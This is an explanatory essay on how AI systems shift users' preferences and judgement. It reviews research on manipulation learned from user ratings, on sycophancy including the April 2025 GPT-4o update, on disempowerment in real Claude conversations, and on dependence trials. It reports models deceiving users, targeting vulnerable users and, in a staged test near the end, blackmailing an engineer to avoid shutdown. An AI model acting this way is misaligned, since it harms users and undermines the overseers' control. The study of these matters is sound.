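### Which week's preferences count?

Methods for aligning AI systems usually treat a person's preferences as one fixed scoring rule. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when that rule can change, including through the system's own influence.

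Suppose a recommender sends a reader either long articles or short clips each week. She values a week of articles at 1 point and a week of clips at 0.5. But one week of clips changes her taste, and from then on she values a week of clips at 2 points, while articles are still worth 1. Over ten weeks, the totals are:

Articles: 10 × 1 = 10

Clips, scored by her taste at the time: 0.5 + 9 × 2 = 18.5

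Clips, scored by her original taste: 10 × 0.5 = 5

A system trained to maximise her weekly ratings will send clips. Sending clips loses half a point in the first week but gains a point in every later one, so clips are ahead by 2.5 to 2 after two weeks.

The reader's ten ratings are consistent with the recommender having either helped or manipulated her. By her later taste, it helped her by introducing her to something she enjoys twice as much as articles. But by her original taste, it halved the value of her reading and raised its own score by changing what she likes, which looks like manipulation.

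We cannot tell from the numbers alone which description is right. If the articles were pop songs and the clips were opera, most people would call the same sequence an education. Carroll and colleagues give their own examples, in which the influence seems welcome when the same mathematics is given a different story. Whether the clips manipulated her depends on how they changed her taste, which her ratings do not measure.

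The formal model extends the Markov decision process, a standard description of step-by-step choice in which a system acts, the world changes and a reward follows. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how she judges an outcome. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. The designer must therefore choose whose judgement scores each step. Three of the options, over H steps, are:

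Real-time reward: the sum of R_θ(t), using her state at each step t

Initial reward: the sum of R_θ(0), using her state at the start

Final reward: the sum of R_θ(H), using her state at the end

A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no single plan is best under every state the person could reach. The reader's situation is ambiguous because articles are best according to her first taste and clips are best according to her second. Carroll and colleagues also consider cases where a person has two possible states and cannot return from the second to the first. They prove that a system that maximises real-time reward will change the person if it plans far enough ahead and the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average without it. In the reader's case, the average is 2 after the change and 1 without it.

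They compare eight objectives. The table shows how each applies to the reader, assuming her taste would have stayed the same without the recommender.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Articles | Clips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers each week | 10 | 18.5 | Clips |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | 10 | 20 | Clips |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | 10 | 5 | Articles |
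| Myopic reward | Hers this week, ignoring later weeks | 1 | 0.5 | Articles |
| Natural shifts reward | Hers as it would have been without the system | 10 | 5 | Articles |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers each week, but the system may not alter her taste | 10 | Forbidden | Articles |
| Privileged reward | Whichever taste the designer declares correct | 10 | 5 or 20 | Up to the designer |
| ParetoUD | Every taste she could have; each must find the plan at least as good as having no system | 10 | 5 and 20 | Depends on what she would do without the system |

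Four of the objectives protect the original reader here, but each does badly in other cases. A myopic system will send clickbait, which people click on today and resent later, and YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason. Optimizing for initial reward can lock people in. If the recommender first measures the reader's taste after her week of clips, it will keep her on clips and steer her back if she tires of them. Optimizing for initial reward can also make people miserable, as in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life, and a system serving that initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

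Banning the system from changing a person's tastes is the safest of the four options, but in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examine, it would allow the system only to do nothing. It would also forbid what a good tutor or therapist does.

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, the last objective in the table, to allow influence that every version of the person would welcome. It also often permits only inaction, and it depends heavily on the no-interaction baseline, which is what would have happened without the recommender. If the reader would have found the articles by herself, clips fail the test, because by her first taste they are worth 5 points and the articles 10. If she would otherwise have spent the time on something worth nothing to her, clips pass because both tastes value them above zero, even though by her first taste they give her only half the value of the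 articles.

Recommenders trained on clicks roughly maximise real-time reward. Chatbots are usually trained by having people compare finished answers, which is closer to maximising final reward because the person judges an answer after it has had its effect. The examples are very simple, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The difficulty arises even though Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows everyone's preferences and how they will change, which no real company does.

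### Simulated users with a weakness

Williams and colleagues tested this worry experimentally in 2024. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

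There were four kinds of conversation. In the first, a user told a therapy chatbot about an urge, such as to take drugs, and liked being encouraged. In the second, the assistant tried to book a ticket but its booking tool failed, and the user could not see the failure. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

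Within a few rounds, the model had learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft. It told customers that failed bookings had succeeded. It left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, so that more of the simulated users went ahead with them, and it agreed with political views, however extreme. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, including one about three times as large, also became more harmful after the same training.

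These users were built to reward bad answers, so the results show only that training will find such a weakness if it exists. A second experiment is more worrying because the researchers changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The background text hinted that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the rest were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the researchers did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible. Real users also reveal a lot about themselves without meaning to, as Staab and colleagues found with Reddit comments.

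The researchers then tried two remedies. First, they mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could mislead a company that relied on them.

The other remedy used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried filtering with a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, as well as using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk customers out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to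 visit New York in such weather. Customers may never notice this kind of manipulation, whereas they will discover a missing ticket at the airport.

Standard tests for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) often failed to detect the change, as did a test for toxic language. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. The tests are unlikely to contain the cues that trigger the harmful replies.

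When the researchers let the model reason in private before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. This is weak evidence of intent, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But it suggests that a model's stated concern for users' welfare is poor evidence of good behaviour.

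The study's main weakness is that no real person took part. Real deployment would have been expensive and, with these topics, hard to justify ethically. Williams and colleagues point to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback produced models that misled real annotators about whether answers were correct. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. Attempts to train on conversations of up to ten exchanges were unstable and did not make the model more harmful, so the experiments provide little evidence about influence that builds up over months.

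### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder case affected real users six months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. In an "early assessment", OpenAI said the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said user ratings had probably made the shift worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

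OpenAI had tested the model before release. It did well on automated evaluations, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users, the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

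By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear to OpenAI. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A myopic objective has this weakness because it counts the thumbs up that a flattering answer earns immediately but not any damage to the user that comes later.

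OpenAI has not published figures that separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes, so the episode does not prove that the ratings caused the sycophancy. It is better evidence of a weakness in the safeguards, because the company measured whether users liked the model, and users can like a model that is bad for them.

The flattery was also easy to spot because it was widespread. If an update had harmed only a vulnerable 2% of users, and they had liked it, average approval would have risen slightly, which would have registered as an improvement in the A/B test. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. The second promise would matter more in such a case, because the sycophancy tests that Williams and colleagues used missed the behaviour that targeted vulnerable users.

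OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so users who noticed that the assistant had become more encouraging could not tell whether the assistant had changed or their ideas had improved.

Later research has strengthened the evidence linking flattery to approval in real people. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, summarises a study that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. Sycophantic replies were common across leading AI models. They made people less willing to take responsibility or repair conflicts with others, yet people trusted, preferred and depended on the system more. In usage data, people also gave higher ratings to conversations that weakened their own judgement.

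### Bias that passes from people to machines and back

Ratings can also be wrong because people gradually adopt a system's errors, even when the system gains nothing from it. Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, with 1,401 participants across a series of experiments, most with 50 to 120 people each.

In the first experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements. On new sets, the network chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

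The network had amplified the error because the judgements were noisy. People were right only 63% of the time, and when the faces poorly predict the answers in the training data, a network can improve its predictions by favouring the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the network on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad". It then chose "more sad" every time. When they used correct answers, again with 53% "more sad", the network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

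A new group of 50 people then judged 300 sets of faces. After each judgement, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. Before working with the network, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Their initial answers were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials with the network, and 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they had learned its bias rather than just copied its answers.

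For comparison, the researchers replaced the network with people. A second group of 50 studied the first group's answers and then judged new faces. They chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly more than the first group. A third group saw the second group's answers and did not become measurably more biased. They changed their answer in 11% of the cases where the other person disagreed, compared with 33% for people who disagreed with the network.

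The network's answers were more biased than the human ones, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of stronger bias from the effect of the answers coming from a machine. Two further groups help to do this. When people saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, their "more sad" judgements rose from 50.5% to 55.3%. When people saw human answers but believed they came from an AI, the figure rose from 49.0% to 54.6%. Both the content of the answers and the AI label therefore contributed.

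In another task, people estimated what share of moving dots was drifting to the right. An algorithm that overstated the share by about 25 points gradually raised their estimates, while an accurate one cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The two algorithms had equally large effects, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

In another experiment, people briefly viewed pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The pictures showed White men 85% of the time. Afterwards, people picked a White man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

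Nobody was trying to shift anyone's judgement in these cases, and people had some reason to trust the source they were learning from, so this isn't manipulation in the ordinary sense. The shifts matter here because the people affected may supply the next round of data. Pedreschi (2025) describes human–AI coevolution as a potentially endless loop of this sort. Dohnány et al. argue that a similar loop between chatbots and vulnerable users could reinforce harmful beliefs and increase social isolation, though they offer this as a framework, not an experimental result.

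In their main experiment, Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the judgements of the people it had biased, so nobody can tell from these results whether the bias would keep growing or level off. They also did not test how long the effect lasts.

### Mutual adaptation with a cap

If people and AI systems are going to change each other anyway, perhaps designers should plan for it. Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, argue that training a system only to fit people's preferences treats human thinking as fixed and wastes what people could learn from machines. Their ideal is a chess grandmaster who works with a chess program and improves by learning from its strengths, without blindly following its moves.

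The test of this idea was a navigation game in which an AI system moves around an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles but sees only the nine squares around it. Its partner sees the whole map and sends short messages, such as a direction or a number. In the mutual version, both partners adapt and develop a shared code, and a third program advises the partner. The pair reached the goal in 85.5% of games, compared with 70.3% when only the AI system adapted.

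However, the partner was a program. Li and Song gave it some human-like features, such as occasional mistakes in its messages, but it had no interests that the AI system could damage. The one-way version also lacked the adviser and the components for building a shared code, so some of the 15-point gap may have come from these parts rather than from mutual adaptation.

Li and Song limit how far each side may move from its starting behaviour. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. If Q gives the probability of each possible action x at the start and P gives it now, then:

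D(P‖Q) = the sum over x of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

The result is zero if behaviour has not changed, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. Each side has a budget, τ. Training adds this penalty to whatever else it is trying to minimise:

λ_A × max(0, D_A − τ_A) + λ_H × max(0, D_H − τ_H)

A is the AI system and H is the human partner. Neither side is penalized while it stays within its budget. When one goes over, its weight λ rises after each update until its behaviour is back within budget.

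In a separate set of tests by Li and Song, pairs with tight budgets succeeded in 6% of games and pairs with loose budgets in 16%. They take this as a sign that more freedom to adapt helps. But all 15 variants in those tests succeeded only 3% to 16% of the time, far below the main result of 85.5%, and Li and Song do not explain the gap. The two rates would also fit two and five successes in 32 games each, which would be too few to support a conclusion about budgets.

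They also report that mutual adaptation improved safety by 23%, where safety means reaching the goal and avoiding collisions under unfamiliar conditions. They did not measure harmful influence on the partner, so we have to work out from the formula whether the cap would limit it.

Suppose that each evening the widower is equally likely to phone a friend or talk to his companion app. If the app's influence raises the chance of either choice to 60%, the divergence is about 0.02, so a cap on divergence that permits one change also permits the other. The same problem arose with real people in the dots experiment, where the accurate and biased algorithms moved their judgement by equal amounts. A cap tight enough to prevent the bias would also have prevented the improvement. A cap of zero would be something like the ban on all influence that Carroll and colleagues found so restrictive.

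A cap can also miss a large harm that happens rarely. Suppose the widower makes a thousand choices, and the app changes only one of them, raising the chance that he signs over his savings from 1% to 99%. The divergence for that choice is about 4.5, but averaged over all thousand it is 0.0045, which is within a cap of 0.02. An average over many users would hide severe harm to a few in the same way. A separate limit for each person and each important decision would catch such harm and slow the kind of gradual drift that Glickman and Sharot observed, but it still could not distinguish good advice from bad.

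The human budget would also be hard to apply to an actual product. In Li and Song's training procedure, the penalty for exceeding the budget applies when the simulated human updates its behaviour, so the simulated human limits its own change. Real people can't be given such a penalty, so an operator would have to record how each user behaved before using the product, keep measuring how far that behaviour had shifted, and penalise the AI system for causing the shift. The operator would then be collecting even more information about the people the budget is supposed to protect.

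## How often do people give up their own judgement to AI systems?

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward harmful answers, so their experiments can't show how often real people let an AI system judge for them. Measuring that requires records of real conversations, which operators hold. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed a random sample of about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025.

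### Potential and actual disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. By values they mean lasting principles, not passing preferences. The word "situationally" distinguishes this from simply having few options. A prisoner, for example, has few options but can still understand his circumstances and act on what he cares about.

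In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort her beliefs by leading her to think the land is degraded scrub. It might distort her value judgement by pressuring her into ranking economic needs above the environment when she holds the opposite view. Or she might be short of time, ask it to draft her public comment, and submit something that misstates her position, which distorts her action but leaves her beliefs and values intact.

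The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a user valued, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare it to a patient's position with a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes what the patient understands about the illness. This potential exists even if the doctor always does what the patient would want, just as a kind master still dominates his slave in Pettit's example. The researchers counted disempowerment as *actual* only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message she had sent.

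### The rates

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were almost irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233 conversations for each kind of distortion, from none to severe. Failing to correct a wrong statistic counted as mild potential for belief distortion, and confirming a delusion counted as severe. For actions, a severe rating meant that the user had handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

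The table gives the results, including some rates from Anthropic's own summary of the study. The last column shows what each rate would mean for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day.

| What the model looked for | Share of conversations | Conversations per day at 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | 76,000 |
| Severe potential for distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | about 48,000 |
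| Severe potential for distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 | about 17,000 |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | about 0.3% (roughly 1 in 300) | about 300,000 |
| Signs of actually distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs of actually distorted actions | 0.018% | 18,000 |

Sharma and colleagues consider 100 million a conservative figure, since ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users. But they calculated the daily counts by applying Claude's rates to other companies' chatbots, and they expect rates to differ substantially between companies.

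Signs that users' actions were actually distorted are slightly more common than severe potential for such distortion, because the researchers also looked for these signs in conversations with moderate potential. About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, and roughly one in ten of these contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief. About 13,200 had moderate or severe potential for distorted actions, and roughly one in fifty of these contained signs of actual distortion. The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements. All these counts are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message a week later has little reason to tell the chatbot.

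The rates also depend heavily on the topic. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or society and culture. (Anthropic's summary gives slightly higher figures.) The rate was below 1% in conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of the sample. The average across all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for someone who uses Claude mainly to discuss her marriage.

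One reader who commented on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a forum post announcing the study, suspected that false alarms alone could account for rates this low. The worry is reasonable, because Claude Opus 4.5 rated about 1% of the conversations it assessed as severe for beliefs, and wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in a hundred would produce that whole figure. On 50 conversations that a person also rated, the model gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and was within one step 96% of the time, but 50 conversations are too few to rule out an error rate of 1%. In a separate check, the first filter made the opposite error, discarding about 12% of the conversations that should have gone through. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise, and the table is best read as rough magnitudes.

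The study also counted conversations rather than people. The researchers could not link conversations from the same user, so one person who consults Claude about everything may account for dozens of the flagged cases. Another person may hand over their judgement so gradually that no single conversation looks unusual.

*Who's in Charge?* has four authors, two of whom, including the lead author, worked at Anthropic. Anthropic also supplied the conversations and made the models that rated them. The machine-learning conference ICML lists it among its 2026 posters, so the paper has had some outside review. Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, which would let another company run the same analysis on its own users, but outsiders cannot check the original conversations.

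### Validation, verdicts and scripts

Most of the potential for distorted beliefs came from Claude agreeing with what users already thought. It seldom invented false information. The beliefs were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were watching them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". In another group, it assured people that they were prophets or divine beings. These conversations tended to escalate as users built on each confirmation. Some users then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most of those who acted on such beliefs kept them.

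Claude's value judgements were most often verdicts on people it knew only from the user's account. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", divided blame by percentage and told users to leave. Users asked for these verdicts with questions like "am I wrong?" and rarely disputed the answers. If the translator asked about the quarrel with her sister and accepted such a verdict, she would be relying on a judgement based only on her side of the story.

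Distorted actions mostly involved people using scripts Claude had written. In one group of conversations, users had Claude write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, with emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before replying. They sent the messages almost unchanged and immediately returned for the next one. Some people who had sent partners or relatives messages written by Claude regretted it immediately. They wrote "It wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their intuition.

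Users rarely treated Claude as a master. Those who did called it "Master" or "owner", described themselves as its servants, and asked its permission for everyday decisions. The researchers analysed 539 conversations that a classifier had labelled as treating Claude as an authority. In the largest group, users treated Claude only as an expert or mentor. The classifier also mislabelled some conversations in which the user demanded that Claude call him master.

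Other users depended on Claude without submitting to it. One group consulted it about almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. In roughly a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user had no working support from other people, either having nobody or having rejected their help.

### Who is at risk, and why the rate rose

Sharma and colleagues measured four "amplifying factors", which they didn't count as disempowerment but expected to make it more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, was the most common. Severe attachment to Claude appeared in about 1 in 1,200 conversations, severe dependence in 1 in 2,500, and severe deference to its authority in 1 in 3,900. The more severe a factor was, the more often the conversation had potential for disempowerment. Conversations flagged for these factors were also more likely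 to contain signs of actual disempowerment, especially when the user was attached to Claude or treated it as an authority.

These are correlations, and the same model rated both the risk factors and the outcomes from the same transcript, so a conversation that sounds alarming could get high scores on everything. The pattern is still plausible, because someone like the widower, who confides mainly in his companion app, has fewer people than most who might tell him that advice is bad.

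The researchers looked for changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps these for longer. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual disempowerment also rose that summer but fell towards the end of the period.

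The June rise came soon after Anthropic released the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the increase built up over several months, and a new model alone should have caused a sudden jump. Anthropic also says that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models, which makes it less likely that Claude simply became more flattering. Conversations on risky topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the change in topics can't fully explain the increase.

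The people giving ratings may have changed too. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer users click a thumbs down to complain about them. Personal conversations would then make up a larger share of the rated sample even if their number had not grown. Or users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude. It isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right, and the researchers do not claim to know the cause.

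### Do people like it?

Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to the average conversation, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. Training on such approval can reinforce the behaviour, as it did with the simulated users. But a rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated replies that disagreed with them.

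Ratings were lower than average when a conversation contained signs that the user's actions had actually been distorted. This is almost true by definition, because regret was one of the signs. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average. A company can learn about a mistake from a thumbs down only if the user has noticed the mistake.

Companies often train AI systems with a preference model, a program that learns to predict which responses people would prefer and scores new ones. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations in which a user invited a disempowering response, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 responses to each, and another model marked which ones were disempowering. For example, if a user asked Claude to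 settle a question of values, a direct verdict counted as disempowering, but asking about the user's own values did not.

The researchers then took N of these responses and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. The larger N is, the more the preference model determines the result. The share of disempowering responses would therefore rise with N if the model favoured them and fall if it penalised them, but the share barely changed.

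This is more reassuring than the thumbs data, since the preference model neither favoured nor penalised disempowering responses. Training with it would probably leave the problem unchanged. However, the prompts were artificial, and the model that marked the responses was inconsistent. It sometimes gave different marks to identical advice because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". This inconsistency could have hidden a real preference for or against disempowering responses.

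### What randomised trials add

Researchers cannot determine from usage data whether Claude made people dependent or dependent people sought out Claude. They can find out by randomly assigning people to AI systems in experiments.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what users have done. The models did so about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had voted that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models told 51% of them, on average, that they were not.

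In the more realistic of two experiments, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI system over eight rounds. Those with a sycophantic system rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those with a system that didn't flatter them. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the replies better, trusted the system more, and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect.

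This is good evidence that flattery changes people's judgement of their own conduct. It is weaker evidence of dependence, because the researchers measured only trust and willingness to return after a single conversation. The experiment also had no group that thought about the conflict without an AI system, so some of the difference may come from the other system talking people out of their view.

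Dependence takes longer to develop. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. According to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), they registered their questions in advance, used standard questionnaires for loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, and also measured how much participants socialised with other people.

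In their revised account of the trial, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions. That counts against the idea that an engaging voice or personal topics quickly make the average user lonely or dependent. But every condition involved a chatbot, so we cannot learn from the trial whether using one is better or worse than using none.

A larger trial in Britain did find effects, perhaps because it changed how the AI system behaved. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 adults talked to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model more or less "relationship-seeking" by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activity. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions,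 claimed to have had experiences and showed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and avoided all this. Participants discussed either personal matters or British politics.

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also became about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the system more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from research on addiction.

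The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of this kind of dependency, which is close to what chance alone would produce. They sorted people into four groups by whether their liking and their wanting had each gone up or down. If the two trends were random and unrelated, about a quarter of people would land in each group. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the dependency pattern. When relationship-seeking was combined with personal conversations, it was one more for every 11.

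Kirk and colleagues' closest measure of giving up judgement is reliance, which covers wanting to discuss problems with the system between sessions, acting on its advice and using information from it. Reliance depended more on what people talked about than on how warm the system was. Talking about personal matters instead of politics raised it by almost 9 points, while the relationship-seeking versions of the system raised it by only about 3. The gap between personal and political conversations widened from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the last.

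A moderate level of warmth had the strongest effects on attachment, since the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat less relationship-seeking than the moderate version, but closer to it than to any other version they tested.

After a month, people who used relationship-seeking versions of the AI system were not measurably better or worse off emotionally or socially than those who used relationship-avoiding versions. People who had discussed personal matters ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics. Sharma and colleagues cite a second randomised trial, by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), which also found no lasting benefit to well-being, although people readily followed the AI system's personal advice.

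Earlier evidence looked more favourable. In a week-long experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily chat, and on four of the seven days they were significantly less lonely than a control group. Both results can be right, because this experiment measured loneliness just after each chat. Kirk and colleagues also found that relationship-seeking versions lifted people's mood straight afterwards, but the lift shrank over the month and left no lasting improvement. The widower may truthfully say that his companion makes him feel better every evening, and still be no less lonely at the end of the month.

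### When people choose to defer

Many of the people in Sharma and colleagues' data asked for what Claude gave them, and Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. A woman who finds it exhausting to write to her former husband may sensibly let an assistant do it, just as she might use a solicitor. If she has chosen this, it seems patronising to call her disempowered.

Sharma and colleagues accept much of this objection. They note that children properly defer to their parents, and that some adults willingly give up authority in relationships. They don't think losing a skill is disempowering in itself, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still get where she wants to go. In their view, deference does harm when it leads to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not the person's own, or to actions that go against her values. They also allow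 that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

The reply is convincing for beliefs. Someone who asks whether her neighbours are spying on her wants to know the truth, and a false confirmation is no less harmful because she asked. The reply is less convincing for value judgements and actions, because those ratings measure how much the user delegates. A user who hands over most of her decisions gets a severe rating even if she would endorse them all on reflection. Some unknown share of the 1 in 6,000 conversations with severe potential for distorted actions must involve people who lost nothing they cared about.

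The figures for actual distortion come closer to measuring a loss, but they rely partly on regret, an imperfect sign of it. A woman may regret that her message ended a relationship even though she meant every word. People may also feel no regret because they have adjusted to the arrangement, as in Emerson's account of cost reduction.

Sharma and colleagues think voluntary deference is riskier without informed consent or adequate safeguards. Medicine has both, since doctors have extensive ethical training and a recognised duty to act in the patient's interest. But chatbot users usually cannot find out what the operator has trained the system to favour. If a month with a relationship-seeking system makes people want more AI companionship, their later decision to rely on one is partly a result of that use.

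Even deference that a person fully endorses can increase the operator's power in Emerson's sense. If the translator lets the assistant handle every awkward email, she may be happy with the results, but she will get out of practice, and her clients will get used to emails she could not easily write herself.

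## Have AI systems threatened or pressured people?

AI models have blackmailed fictional people in staged tests, and in 2026 AI agents pressured at least two real people. Both maintained free software, and neither gave in. These incidents are less well known than the tests but harder to dismiss.

### The blackmail test

In 2025, Anthropic published a case study of what it called agentic misalignment. Models from several companies, acting as agents in fictional dilemmas, sometimes did serious harm to achieve their goals. In the best-known example, models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes some of the reasoning that models produced in this test.

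In one version of the scenario, the model can read and send a company's email, and its goal is to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that an employee, Kyle, is about to wipe it with the approval of the company's leaders, and that Kyle is having an affair. A colleague has already argued against the wipe and failed. One model reasoned that its removal would end its work for American interests, conceded that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", and decided to do it anyway.

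If Kyle were real, this would be coercion on almost any account. The model makes the threat, and Kyle could lose his marriage. He is entitled to do an approved job without anyone exposing his private life, so refusing the model's demand would leave him worse off than he ought to be. He could still refuse, perhaps by confessing first or telling his managers about the threat. The test measures only what the model does, so it provides no evidence on whether a real Kyle would give in.

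How often models misbehaved depended on their training and on small details of the story. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, took the harmful option an average of 22% of the time across three tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. One experimental model resorted to blackmail 65% of the time. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

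Kutasov and colleagues think the cause was a gap in safety training. At the time, nearly all of Anthropic's safety examples were ordinary chats without tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar role, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in science fiction. The effect of the name fits this explanation, as does a later experiment in which training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the 65% rate to 19%.

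### Newer models

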